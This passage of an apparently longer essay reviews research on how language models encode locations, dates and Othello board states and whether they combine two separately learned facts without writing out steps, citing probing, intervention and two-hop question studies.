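Gurnee and Tegmark collected six datasets: places in the world; places in the United States; places in New York City; historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and newspaper headlines with their publication dates. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and of the smaller Pythia models. The probes' scores rose through the first half of the layers and levelled off. For the largest Llama-2 model, they reached 0.84 for years of death, 0.89 for release dates and 0.75 for headlines. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units scored hardly any better.

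Garg later computed a floor for the place names from their spelling, using counts of two- to four-character sequences.

| Place names | Number | *R*² from spelling alone | *R*² from Llama-2 7B | *R*² from Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, and its score is the floor against which the probes are compared. About a quarter of the world entries came with a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe wouldn't read the vector at the state's name, but the state was still in the text, which probably accounts for some of the floor. Even so, the probes for the world and the United States closed 63% to 77% of the gap between the floor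 and a ceiling of 1. A more sophisticated predictor based on spelling could reduce their lead. For New York City, the larger model's score of 0.36 lies within the uncertainty of the floor, so it is no evidence of a street-level map.

A probe could also score well if the model recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn the latitude of each country's middle and assign it to every place in that country, so the map would exist only in the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries when they fitted the probe. They measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 50%. For the largest model, the share rose from 7% to 16% when a place's country was left out of the fitting data. The probes usually put a missing country in the right direction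 relative to the others but at the wrong absolute position. The researchers called this weak evidence for genuine spatial features, since a hierarchy of regional labels could produce the same pattern.

The more relevant test for a common format is whether one direction encodes latitude for every kind of place. A probe trained without one type of place, such as lakes, still worked nearly as well on that type, with the error rising from 11% to 15%. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 16% to 27%, so it is less clear that dates share a code. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference to the score, which is consistent with the code forming whenever the name appears. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score noticeably, so the code depended at least partly on context.

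Some evidence suggests that Llama-2 uses these codes. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose weights pointed along the probe's directions. Fixing one of these neurons at different values in the 7-billion-parameter model changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous work appeared. Switching off another hurt predictions most in cases such as predicting the word "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna being among the tallest volcanoes there. These experiments cover statements about where and when things are. They don't show that the model can use a location it has just worked out to reach another fact.

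### The board inside Othello-GPT

With real text, it is hard to tell which information a model computes and which is already in its input. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) avoided much of this problem by using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares, such as "C5", and the model had to predict a legal next move. The researchers did not give it the rules or show it a board.

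Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising games could not explain this. The researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, about a quarter of all possible games. A model trained on the rest still made an illegal prediction in only 0.02% of test positions.

Linear probes were wrong about whether a square of the board was black, white or empty at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear.

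Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, while one for black, white and empty never got above about 75%. The two descriptions are equivalent if one knows whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones, and a linear probe cannot reverse its reading on every other move because it can only add up contributions.

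Garg's text-only baseline, which uses who placed each disc but ignores flips, supports the revised reading. It labels squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, which is higher than the linear probe's accuracy on the same labels. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline reaches 81% and the probe reaches 99%, so the model's vectors must contain the effects of flips.

A format includes a convention for representing information, and this matters for facts too. Any component that reads squares as "black" or "white" could use little of a board encoded as "mine" and "yours", even though the encoding covers the whole board. Similarly, if a model encoded Hay one way as an answer and another way as a starting point, that difference would be enough to stop a second lookup.

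Both groups also changed the board inside the model. Li and colleagues adjusted the vectors until the probe reported one altered square, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the vectors alone. It was 0.06 in positions that no legal game can reach, which the model cannot have encountered in training. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10, by simply adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer:

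$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

Here *p* is the direction for a label such as "mine", and *α* sets the size of the push. The model thus uses the board code to choose moves, and a reader that takes its input from the code works even on boards that are new to it. The place probes were mostly not tested for this.

The finding extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in very similar ways. This is good evidence about what transformers can learn from sequences of moves, but Othello is a small world with fixed rules, unlike the world that ordinary text describes.

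### A good map can rest on local rules

A 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT found a neuron that applies a rule for flipping discs to only one set of squares. Roughly, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person writing an Othello program would probably write one flipping rule and apply it everywhere. The neuron's rule is sometimes wrong, for example when one of the discs in between belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the error.

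The same researchers found hundreds of neurons that detect board patterns that make a particular move legal. Their best guess was that the model is a large collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a more general algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. When the board is nearly full, there may be simpler ways to tell which squares are playable. Changing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these endgames, so the model seems to use several methods together.

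The board code is just as much a common format if local rules produce it, because how widely other components can use a code doesn't depend on what produces it. Fifty rules of thumb could all write to the same square. But a model built this way has no general procedure for items its rules don't cover, so it may generalise well across the millions of positions they do cover and badly just outside them.

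*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for that weakness more directly. Its method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a trained model extrapolates from a small amount of new data. Because so little data is consistent with many conclusions, the model's extrapolations reveal what structure it has learned. The main example is planetary motion. Kepler described the paths of planets, but Newton's account in terms of force also applied to many other motions. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics from orbits should therefore need only a few examples to predict the forces behind them.

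The models in the test predicted orbits well but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when the researchers adapted them to new physics tasks. They behaved more as if they had learned rules specific to the original task. This makes good predictions weaker evidence of a reusable internal model. The same would apply to facts. A network may correctly answer "Hay" whenever someone asks for Russ's spouse without having a code for Hay that helps with anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports that models with a stronger bias towards the true structure did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on it.

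### The same concept in different words

Comparing languages offers a cleaner test of whether a representation depends on its source, since "flower" and "花" mean the same thing but share no characters. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama-2 to translate French words into Chinese. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a vector from a middle layer to see which word it would produce. When the model translated "fleur" into "花", the middle layers favoured the English "flower", and the Chinese word became the most likely only in layers near the output. They suggested that the model passes through a space of concepts that is closer to English than to other languages, as one might expect when most of the training text is English.

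*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu et al., 2024) found that inputs with the same meaning in different languages produced similar vectors in the middle layers, and that changing those vectors using material from one language predictably changed the output in another. The second finding is stronger evidence for a common format, because similar vectors alone could be a by-product of similar training text.

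Models often know a fact in one language but not in others, which suggests that not every fact about an item is attached to that shared code. Jirui Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, found that larger models knew more facts in most languages but were no more consistent from one language to another. When they edited a few new facts into a model in English, the facts carried over only to languages in which the model's answers already agreed closely with its English ones. Omer Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, asked models about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one of twelve languages. The models often answered correctly in that language but incorrectly in others. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so today's failure rate may be lower.

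One possible explanation is that the model forms the shared code only after the layers that retrieve facts about the subject. In the GPT-type models that Geva and colleagues studied, the early feed-forward layers add a subject's attributes to its vector. If the subject's French and English names still have different codes at that stage, the French name may not trigger retrieval of a fact that the model learned in English. The two vectors become similar in the middle layers, which is too late for those early layers to add the fact. This explanation is only a conjecture, but it shows how a model could have a shared code for an item and still have facts about it that are available in only one language.

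*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides another test, using different descriptions within one language. Models saw examples such as "Small, buzzing insect ⇒ bee", then had to give the word for a new description, with the words drawn from a set of 1,854 everyday objects. Llama-3.1 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, gave the exact word 75% of the time after one example and 88% after 24. From about the 40th layer on, the concepts occupied a subspace, a limited set of directions, in which their arrangement stayed much the same from layer to layer. This arrangement also became more similar across different sets of examples as the number of examples grew.

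To test whether the model used this subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted the examples in the prompt and then restored only the part of the vector that lay in the subspace. Around layer 40, this recovered up to 91% of the lost log-probability of the right word, far more than restoring a random subspace of the same size. When they corrupted the final description instead, the recovery reached 98%. The 98% figure is weaker evidence, because by then the subspace may already contain the answer, and restoring it would put the answer back. The 91% figure is harder to explain this way, because the examples contain other words and the model still has to work out the new one.

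Models can also encode more abstract properties, such as truth, in the same way across subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had reported that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. Garg tested how well probes trained on number comparisons could judge claims about Spanish–English translations. A classifier using only the wording scored 49%, about chance, while the published probes reached 97%. Wording cues that predict truth in the number comparisons don't help with the translations, so this result is much stronger evidence of a common code than a high score within either set.

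### Separate parts in separate directions

A common format would work best if the code for one property didn't change when others did. A reader could then find the city in a vector without knowing the language of the prompt or the speaker's mood. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether next-token training alone produces this separation.

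The data came from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three processes each gave one of three outputs and the other two each gave one of four, so there were 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. Each combination became a single token with an arbitrary number. The model received only these numbers, and nothing in them indicated that token 347, for example, stood for five separate outputs.

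A model can track such a source in two ways. It can represent every joint state, which for five processes with three-dimensional states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Or it can give each process its own subspace of 3 − 1 = 2 dimensions, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 in total. (The ones are subtracted because probabilities must add up to one.) As in the counting argument for a common format, the second way needs fewer dimensions because it adds the sizes of the parts instead of multiplying them. If the processes are independent given the token, the smaller representation loses no information.

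The transformers learned something close to the smaller representation. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The subspaces for the five processes became nearly orthogonal, so movement in one had hardly any effect on the others. This also happened in wider models that had ample room for all 242 dimensions, so a lack of space can't be the reason.

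More surprisingly, the models factored their representations even when this made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which ties the five processes together because an observer can't tell whether a given token is informative about all of them or none. With 20% noise, the models still ended up close to the ten-dimensional solution. With more noise, they reached that solution first and then gradually used more dimensions, which improved their predictions. The researchers infer that transformers have a built-in tendency to factor their representations.

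This is the best explanation so far of why a common format might arise, but the experiment used small models and a world whose parts really are separate, whereas facts connect things. The fact that Hay was born in Showing, for example, links a person to a city. Factoring people and cities into perfectly separate subspaces would make each easier to read, but the model would still have to learn the connections between them.

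### Adding new cities to a finished map

Most of this evidence concerns items that appeared throughout a model's training. For separately learned facts, what happens to items introduced later matters just as much. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on the positions of 5,075 real cities and then added 100 invented ones.

The models' data contained city identifiers and the results of geometric calculations, but no coordinates. For example, the line "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two cities. The spelling of an identifier couldn't reveal a city's location, as the spelling of a real name can. The seven tasks also included calculating angles, compass directions and triangle areas, and determining whether two line segments cross.

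Models trained on only one task arranged the cities quite differently from one another. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, while the angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet. With two or three tasks, the arrangements became much more alike, even between models with no task in common, with similarity rising to about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation in the vectors formed a recognisable world map. Models couldn't learn the crossing task alone but could learn it alongside any other task, perhaps because the other task supplied the coordinates it needed. These results fit the common-format view, which predicts that a model is more likely to encode an item in a way that serves all its uses when it has more uses for that item.

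Park then placed the 100 new cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 examples of a single task that involved them. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original data, to prevent forgetting, and a few examples from the other tasks. In principle, enough distances determine a city's location, and the model could already use locations for seven tasks.

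The outcome depended on the task. When the model learned about Atlantis through angles, it could use the new cities substantially better in all the other tasks. When it learned about them through distances, it could use them only for distances. Tasks tended to help each other if they had produced similar arrangements in the single-task models. This is odd because the model that Park fine-tuned had learned all seven tasks together and appeared to have one map for them. Fine-tuning on several tasks at once didn't reliably make the new cities usable across tasks. Some tasks, which Park calls divergent, kept the new cities from being added to the map and made generalisation worse.

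The distance result fits a combination of the views, in which familiar items have a common format and new ones don't. The models already had a map that components for all seven tasks could read, and the training data contained enough information to place the new cities on it. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, produced correct distances in some other way. Experiments that teach a model about Russ and Hay also use fine-tuning, so when the model fails to connect them, the cause may be how it learned the new facts. Facts from its original training could behave differently. The models here were small and their world had only two dimensions, so it is unclear how often this happens in large language models.

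### From a shared map to a combined fact

Two sets of vectors can have the same arrangement without encoding facts in the same format. The measures that Park and Xu and colleagues used to compare arrangements ignore rotation, because rotating all the vectors together leaves the distances between them unchanged. But the same weights can produce different values from the rotated vectors. In the small example above, Paris had the vector (2, 0.9), and weights of 20 and 10 gave its latitude as 49. Rotating all the vectors by 90 degrees moves Paris to (−0.9, 2), and the same weights then give a latitude of 2. Xu and colleagues fitted a rotation between the two subspaces before carrying a difference between two concepts from one prompt to another. A network that has to answer in a single pass would need to have learned such a correction already, or to have kept the axes fixed from the start.

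Even a perfectly stable map may not contain enough information to identify an item. Paris and Versailles have almost the same coordinates but different mayors, so looking up the mayor requires a code for the city itself. In Llama-2, the place codes also reached full quality only about halfway through the network, which would be too late to look up any fact stored in earlier layers.

A common geometry helps a great deal with properties that follow from position. Once a new city has the right coordinates, a single mechanism that reads them can compute its distance from every other city, which yields thousands of facts that weren't in the training data. But however accurately the network places Hay among the other people it represents, that position doesn't imply that Hay, Russ's spouse, was born in Showing. The network has to retrieve the birthplace from a separate fact, using whatever representation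 of Hay it produced when it retrieved the fact about Russ's marriage.

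## Whether models combine facts they never saw together

The most direct way to test whether a model can get from Russ to Showing is to check that it knows both facts and then ask where Russ's spouse was born. Ofir Press and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2022 on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading family of models at the time. Many of their questions were about celebrities. They might ask for the calling code of the country where an actor was born, or for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year of the actor's birth. The models often knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this shortfall the compositionality gap:

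$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{both facts and combination right}}}{N_{\text{both facts right}}}$$

If a model knows both facts for 500 out of 1,000 questions and answers 300 of those 500 correctly, its gap is 40%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) words the definition slightly differently, as the proportion of examples where the model gets both steps right but the combination wrong. Dividing the 200 wrong answers by all 1,000 questions would give 20%, so gaps from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

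The gap remained in the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* also found it in newer models, including Llama 3, and on tasks that have little to do with trivia, such as translating the opposite of a word into Spanish or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

But the gap measures only failures. A model with a gap of 40% still answers the other 60% correctly, and whether it combines facts depends on how it reached those answers. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched a large public training corpus for the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of them, at least one document mentioned both the celebrity and the answer. This was true of every question about a capital city and 98% of those about who was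 US president in the year of a celebrity's birth, but only 21% of those about a country's name in Urdu. Dropping the affected questions would leave 1,278 of the 8,693. One shared document doesn't prove that a model learned the association, but it does mean a right answer can't count as combining separately learned facts.

### Removing shortcuts from real questions

Yang and colleagues then built questions that a model should be able to answer only through the bridge entity. They took pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and discarded those with an obvious shortcut. For example, Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. But she was also born in the United States, so a model could name the right host country without retrieving the year. Names can also reveal the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does. To catch less obvious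 cases, the researchers asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either guessed correctly. They kept the question about Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

Yang and colleagues next removed questions whose answers a model might have memorised. Companies don't publish the training text of their leading models, so the researchers searched six public corpora containing about 4.8 billion different documents. They kept a question only if no document mentioned both the first item and the answer, under any of the names that Wikidata lists for them. This also removed any pair of facts that appeared in the same document, because that document would mention both items. About 32,000 of roughly 100,000 candidate questions remained. The researchers then removed many questions of the most common type, which left 7,232.

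After each model had answered, the researchers made a final set of checks. If a model got a question right, they asked it again without the name, for example which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of an unnamed person's birth. If the model still answered correctly, they excluded the question for that model, because the answer's popularity alone might explain its success. They also excluded cases where the model listed several candidates or wrote the bridge entity before the answer. The final score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knew both facts. This score equals one minus the compositionality gap.

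| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

These were the two best of the 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Their overall scores are nearly useless as a summary, because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. If half had used a country instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 45%. Few country questions remained after filtering, because documents that mention a person often also mention something about the person's country.

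Yang and colleagues suggest that models see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often than facts about years. The model would then have learned from other examples how to get from a country to its anthem or numeric code, and could apply this to a university it has never seen next to either, which would still count as combining facts. Another explanation, which would give the models less credit, is that large models may be able to infer more from some names than GPT-3.5 could. The search for shared documents would not detect a rule that led from the style of a university's name directly to an anthem, because such a rule doesn't depend on the full name. The high country scores held up when the researchers extended the search to the whole web through Google, but that search would miss such a rule too.

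The year scores could also overstate how well models combine facts. A model that knew someone's birth year only to within about 20 years could name a Nobel laureate from that period and be right one time in 20, which is close to the scores in the table. Removing the name from the question would not reveal this guessing, because the guess depends on the name.

Models did much better when they wrote out the steps. GPT-4o scored 92.8% with chain of thought, and its score varied much less with the type of bridge entity. Larger models gained more from writing out the steps than smaller ones, but size helped only slightly when models had to answer at once. GPT-4o was 6.7 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o mini on the questions that suited both.

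To measure how much the precautions mattered, Yang and colleagues also built a second set with almost the same mix of question types but no filtering. Models scored about three times as high on it. This supports the moderate form of the shortcut view, that memory accounts for most of the apparent combination in ordinary tests, but not the claim that it accounts for all of it.

Their cleanest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a much weaker model. Its developers published its training text in the order it was used, along with copies of the model saved throughout training, so Yang and colleagues could check that the first item and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point and probably wasn't guessing. At least one of the 557 saved copies answered 13 of these correctly, and for 12 of the 13 the model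 had learned the single facts first. One correct copy is a lenient standard, and the numbers are small, but the order is what one would expect if the model had combined two facts it had already learned.

### Facts invented for the experiment

Researchers who make up the facts don't need to search any corpus. Balesni and colleagues generated 693 chains like the one from Russ through Hay to Showing. For 450 chains, the training data included the two single facts, the two-hop question with a step-by-step answer, and the same question with an immediate answer, which gave the models plenty of practice at combining facts. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts during training, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. The researchers wrote each item in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences, for a total of 450 × 4 × 30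 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o had all learned the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the held-out questions when they could write out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they scored at chance.

Accuracy can miss partial progress. If a model raised the probability of the right city from 1% to 2%, it would still usually name the wrong one. So for Llama and Qwen the researchers also tracked the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Doubling that probability lowers the loss by about 0.69, however small the probability was. The researchers compared the loss on the right answers with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions, and the two stayed nearly identical throughout training. The models apparently learned nothing that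 linked Russ to Showing. Silent performance also remained at chance when the researchers removed the step-by-step answers, or all the two-hop examples, from the training data.

#### Two attempts to fix it

The researchers first tried to get Llama to store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained it on the first facts while updating only roughly the first 12 of its 32 layers, then on the second facts while updating only the next 12, and then on two-hop questions while updating all layers. They ran this sequence twice so that later stages wouldn't erase earlier ones. The loss on the held-out questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance, and accuracy didn't improve. Training in stages also made the model worse at single facts and at written reasoning. Still, if layer order had been the only obstacle, the model should have started to answer some of the 243 questions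 correctly.

The second attempt was to make the model compute "Hay" on the way. The researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and *c* sets the weight of the extra term. The extra term applied to the vector after the tenth layer, at the last token of the description of the bridge entity, such as "spouse" in "Russ's spouse". One version trained the vector to predict the word "Hay", and the other trained it to point in the same direction as the input code for "Hay".

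Neither version raised the silent score. The second could have been a good test of the conjecture that a code suited to output works poorly as input, since it trained the model to produce the bridge entity in its input form. But the model learned to produce the right vectors only for questions it had trained on. For held-out questions, the similarity to the right input code stayed around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. In the first version, the loss for the bridge entity was around 10, or a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The model never had a usable "Hay" at that point in the network, so the experiment can't show what it would have done with one. Balesni and colleagues note as a further weakness that the extra term didn't reward the model for using the bridge entity in a second lookup.

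#### Facts that share a document or a prompt

When both facts about Hay appeared in the same training document, Llama's silent answers to the held-out questions improved to above chance. It did about as well when the researchers put a sentence or two about the couple's heights and hobbies between the two facts. Inserting facts about three other couples lowered the score, and inserting facts about ten others lowered accuracy to chance, although the loss was still slightly better than chance.

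This result can't show that models combine separately learned facts because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model that sees both facts in one document could learn to link Russ directly to Showing. Accuracy drops as facts about other couples separate the two, which fits that explanation, since a direct link should be harder to learn when the document contains a dozen candidate names.

Llama also scored above chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in random order with the facts about ten other couples. In this test, the model doesn't need to retrieve the facts from its weights. Even so, the models in *Physics of Language Models* barely managed a similar task, and changing the wording, the answer format or the kind of fact didn't help.

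#### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Fine-tuning could have caused the failure, but *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in models trained from scratch. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with a birthday, home town, employer and so on, and gave each person one friend and one enemy. The models learned these biographies during pretraining, and fine-tuning only taught them to answer questions. They answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born.

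When the researchers also fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about one group of these people, the score rose to 8% for that group but stayed at 1% for everyone else. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all failed in the same way. They are tiny by current standards, but their failure shows that the problem can occur without late fine-tuning.

### One invented fact and one familiar one

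Balesni and colleagues got a very different result when they invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created that person's favourite language. The second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, had to come from the model's general training. Earlier documents could not have mentioned the fictional person, and the new training examples did not mention Odersky, so the model never saw the two facts together.

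The researchers built 17 small datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of question about them. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the familiar ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps.

The model could not recall some of the individual facts, which limited its possible score. If it can use only facts it can recall, and recalling one is independent of recalling the other, its highest expected score is 0.99 × 0.65, or about 64%. Its actual score of 20% was therefore 20/64, or roughly 31%, of what was attainable. Correcting for lucky guesses would lower this share. If guessing alone gave 5%, for example, it would be (20 − 5)/(64 − 5), or about 25%. On either figure, the model failed to combine most of the pairs it could recall, but it combined far more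 than chance would explain.

This success refutes the strong form of the shortcut view, and it is hard to explain away. Some names may leak information. The fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, for example, was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess facts about Finland from the name alone. But a surname gives no clue to someone's favourite programming language. Scores also varied widely between categories, so the 20% average may not apply to any particular kind of question.

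Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one comes from general training. Their experiment supports this only when the familiar fact comes second, because they didn't test a familiar first fact with an invented second one, such as a new fact about the spouse of a real person. The order may well matter, since the small transformers of Zhang and colleagues failed when the second fact was the one they hadn't practised.

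The researchers found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases didn't explain the difference between this experiment and the fully invented one. The bridge entity is an obvious possible explanation, since Scala appeared in many of the model's training documents but Hay appeared in only one set of training examples.

### Newer models on natural facts

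Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 commercial and open models on questions about real people and organisations, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts. Writing out the steps still helped, although the advantage seemed to shrink in larger models. Without writing out the steps, many of the models scored zero in most categories of question.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported considerably better results in 2026. A two-hop question in the style he used is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Without writing any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

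Greenblatt designed the questions to limit both guessing and memorised answers. In the Tesla example, someone who knew only that people tend to die between 60 and 95 would pick the right element about once in 36 tries. Few writers would have reason to connect Tesla with radon, so the models' training text probably doesn't contain the answer, but nobody outside the companies can search that text to check. The questions are therefore good evidence that the models link facts without writing out the steps, but weaker evidence that they learned those facts separately.

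The three-hop scores are roughly what one would expect from a model that repeats the same kind of step, with some risk of failure each time. A two-hop question has one link between facts, and a three-hop question has two. If each link worked independently 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the three-hop questions right, which is close to its actual 34%. The same calculation for Opus 4 predicts just under 10%, and it scored 7%. If the models had mostly memorised the answers to two-hop questions, we would have no reason to expect three-hop scores near these values. This is only a rough check, because a longer question also requires the model to know more facts.

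Greenblatt also found that the models did better when the prompt repeated the question, or when meaningless filler such as a run of numbers followed it. Neither adds a readable intermediate step, but the extra tokens give the network more positions at which to compute. They don't add layers, so one wouldn't expect this improvement if the models failed mainly for lack of depth. Repetition may help because the second time the network processes "Tesla", it can draw on the whole question, including what the answer is for. Filler can't provide that context, but it may give the network more chances to retrieve a fact if the first attempt fails.

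Yang and colleagues' 8% and Greenblatt's 60% come from different questions, filters and prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. On the other hand, a bridge entity that is a number, such as 86, is more like a year than a country, and years gave the 2024 models the most trouble. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer among the newest models, so the best score today may be higher.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

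A two-hop question combines two facts that each appear in some document. A model might also combine hundreds of documents to work out a fact that appears in none of them. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". One document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts it somewhere on a large circle. A second distance narrows it down to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which is correct. They used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single document could reveal the location by giving a very short distance.

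City 50337 was Paris. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the models correctly named the hidden city 56% of the time, on average, without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. They could also answer questions about the city's country. For example, when asked to pick a food commonly eaten in that country, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

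In other tasks, models worked out a function's definition from separate input-output pairs, or a coin's bias from individual tosses. One coin test involved telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance, which takes at least 122 tosses to do with 90% confidence. The models' absolute accuracy on that task was low, but the probabilities given by 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 still distinguished the two coins.

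When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on the hidden cities. The fine-tuned models therefore probably learned the location of City 50337, or that it is Paris, gradually during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the location when asked.

The food question is therefore an uncertain test of two-hop reasoning, although Treutlein and colleagues describe it as one. If training made "City 50337" produce nearly the same internal representation as "Paris", the model would need only the lookup it already uses for Paris. It would have learned a new name for Paris and could use everything it already knew about the city.

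This may also explain why Park's small transformers, after learning about new cities from distances, could use what they learned only for distances. Those cities were in the middle of the Atlantic, where the models had no existing item to link them to. City 50337, by contrast, coincided with a place GPT-3.5 had already learned about from many documents.

One part of the study did require models to combine two things they had just learned. After GPT-3.5 learned a set of arithmetic functions from examples, it beat the baseline by 6% at applying one function to the result of another, and by 20% at adding or subtracting two functions. The researchers call this ability weak but statistically significant, and the model had already practiced similar combinations of other functions. So models that could describe a newly learned function fairly well still had trouble using two together, much as Llama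 had trouble combining two invented facts.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to abduction, in which a model uses statements from earlier training to explain examples it sees later. It classes the hidden cities as induction, in which a model finds the pattern common to many observations. It also counts as induction a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and others that models trained to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour. In all these cases the evidence is spread across documents, but the model doesn't necessarily retrieve two stored facts in sequence, as it must for Russ and Hay.

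### Familiar and unfamiliar bridge entities

Only some of these results involve facts that the model certainly or very probably learned separately. The table omits tests that put both facts in one document or prompt, because those tests can't show whether models combine facts they never saw together.

| Test | What kept the facts apart | Bridge entity | Silent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity questions (Press and colleagues) | Nothing; 85% open to a shortcut | Familiar | Partial success |
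| Filtered real questions (Yang and colleagues) | Search of 4.8 billion documents | Countries | Over 80% |
| Filtered real questions (Yang and colleagues) | Search of 4.8 billion documents | Years | About 6% |
| Two invented facts (Balesni and colleagues) | Design of the experiment | New people | Chance |
| Invented biographies (Karmim and colleagues) | Design of the experiment | New people | Chance |
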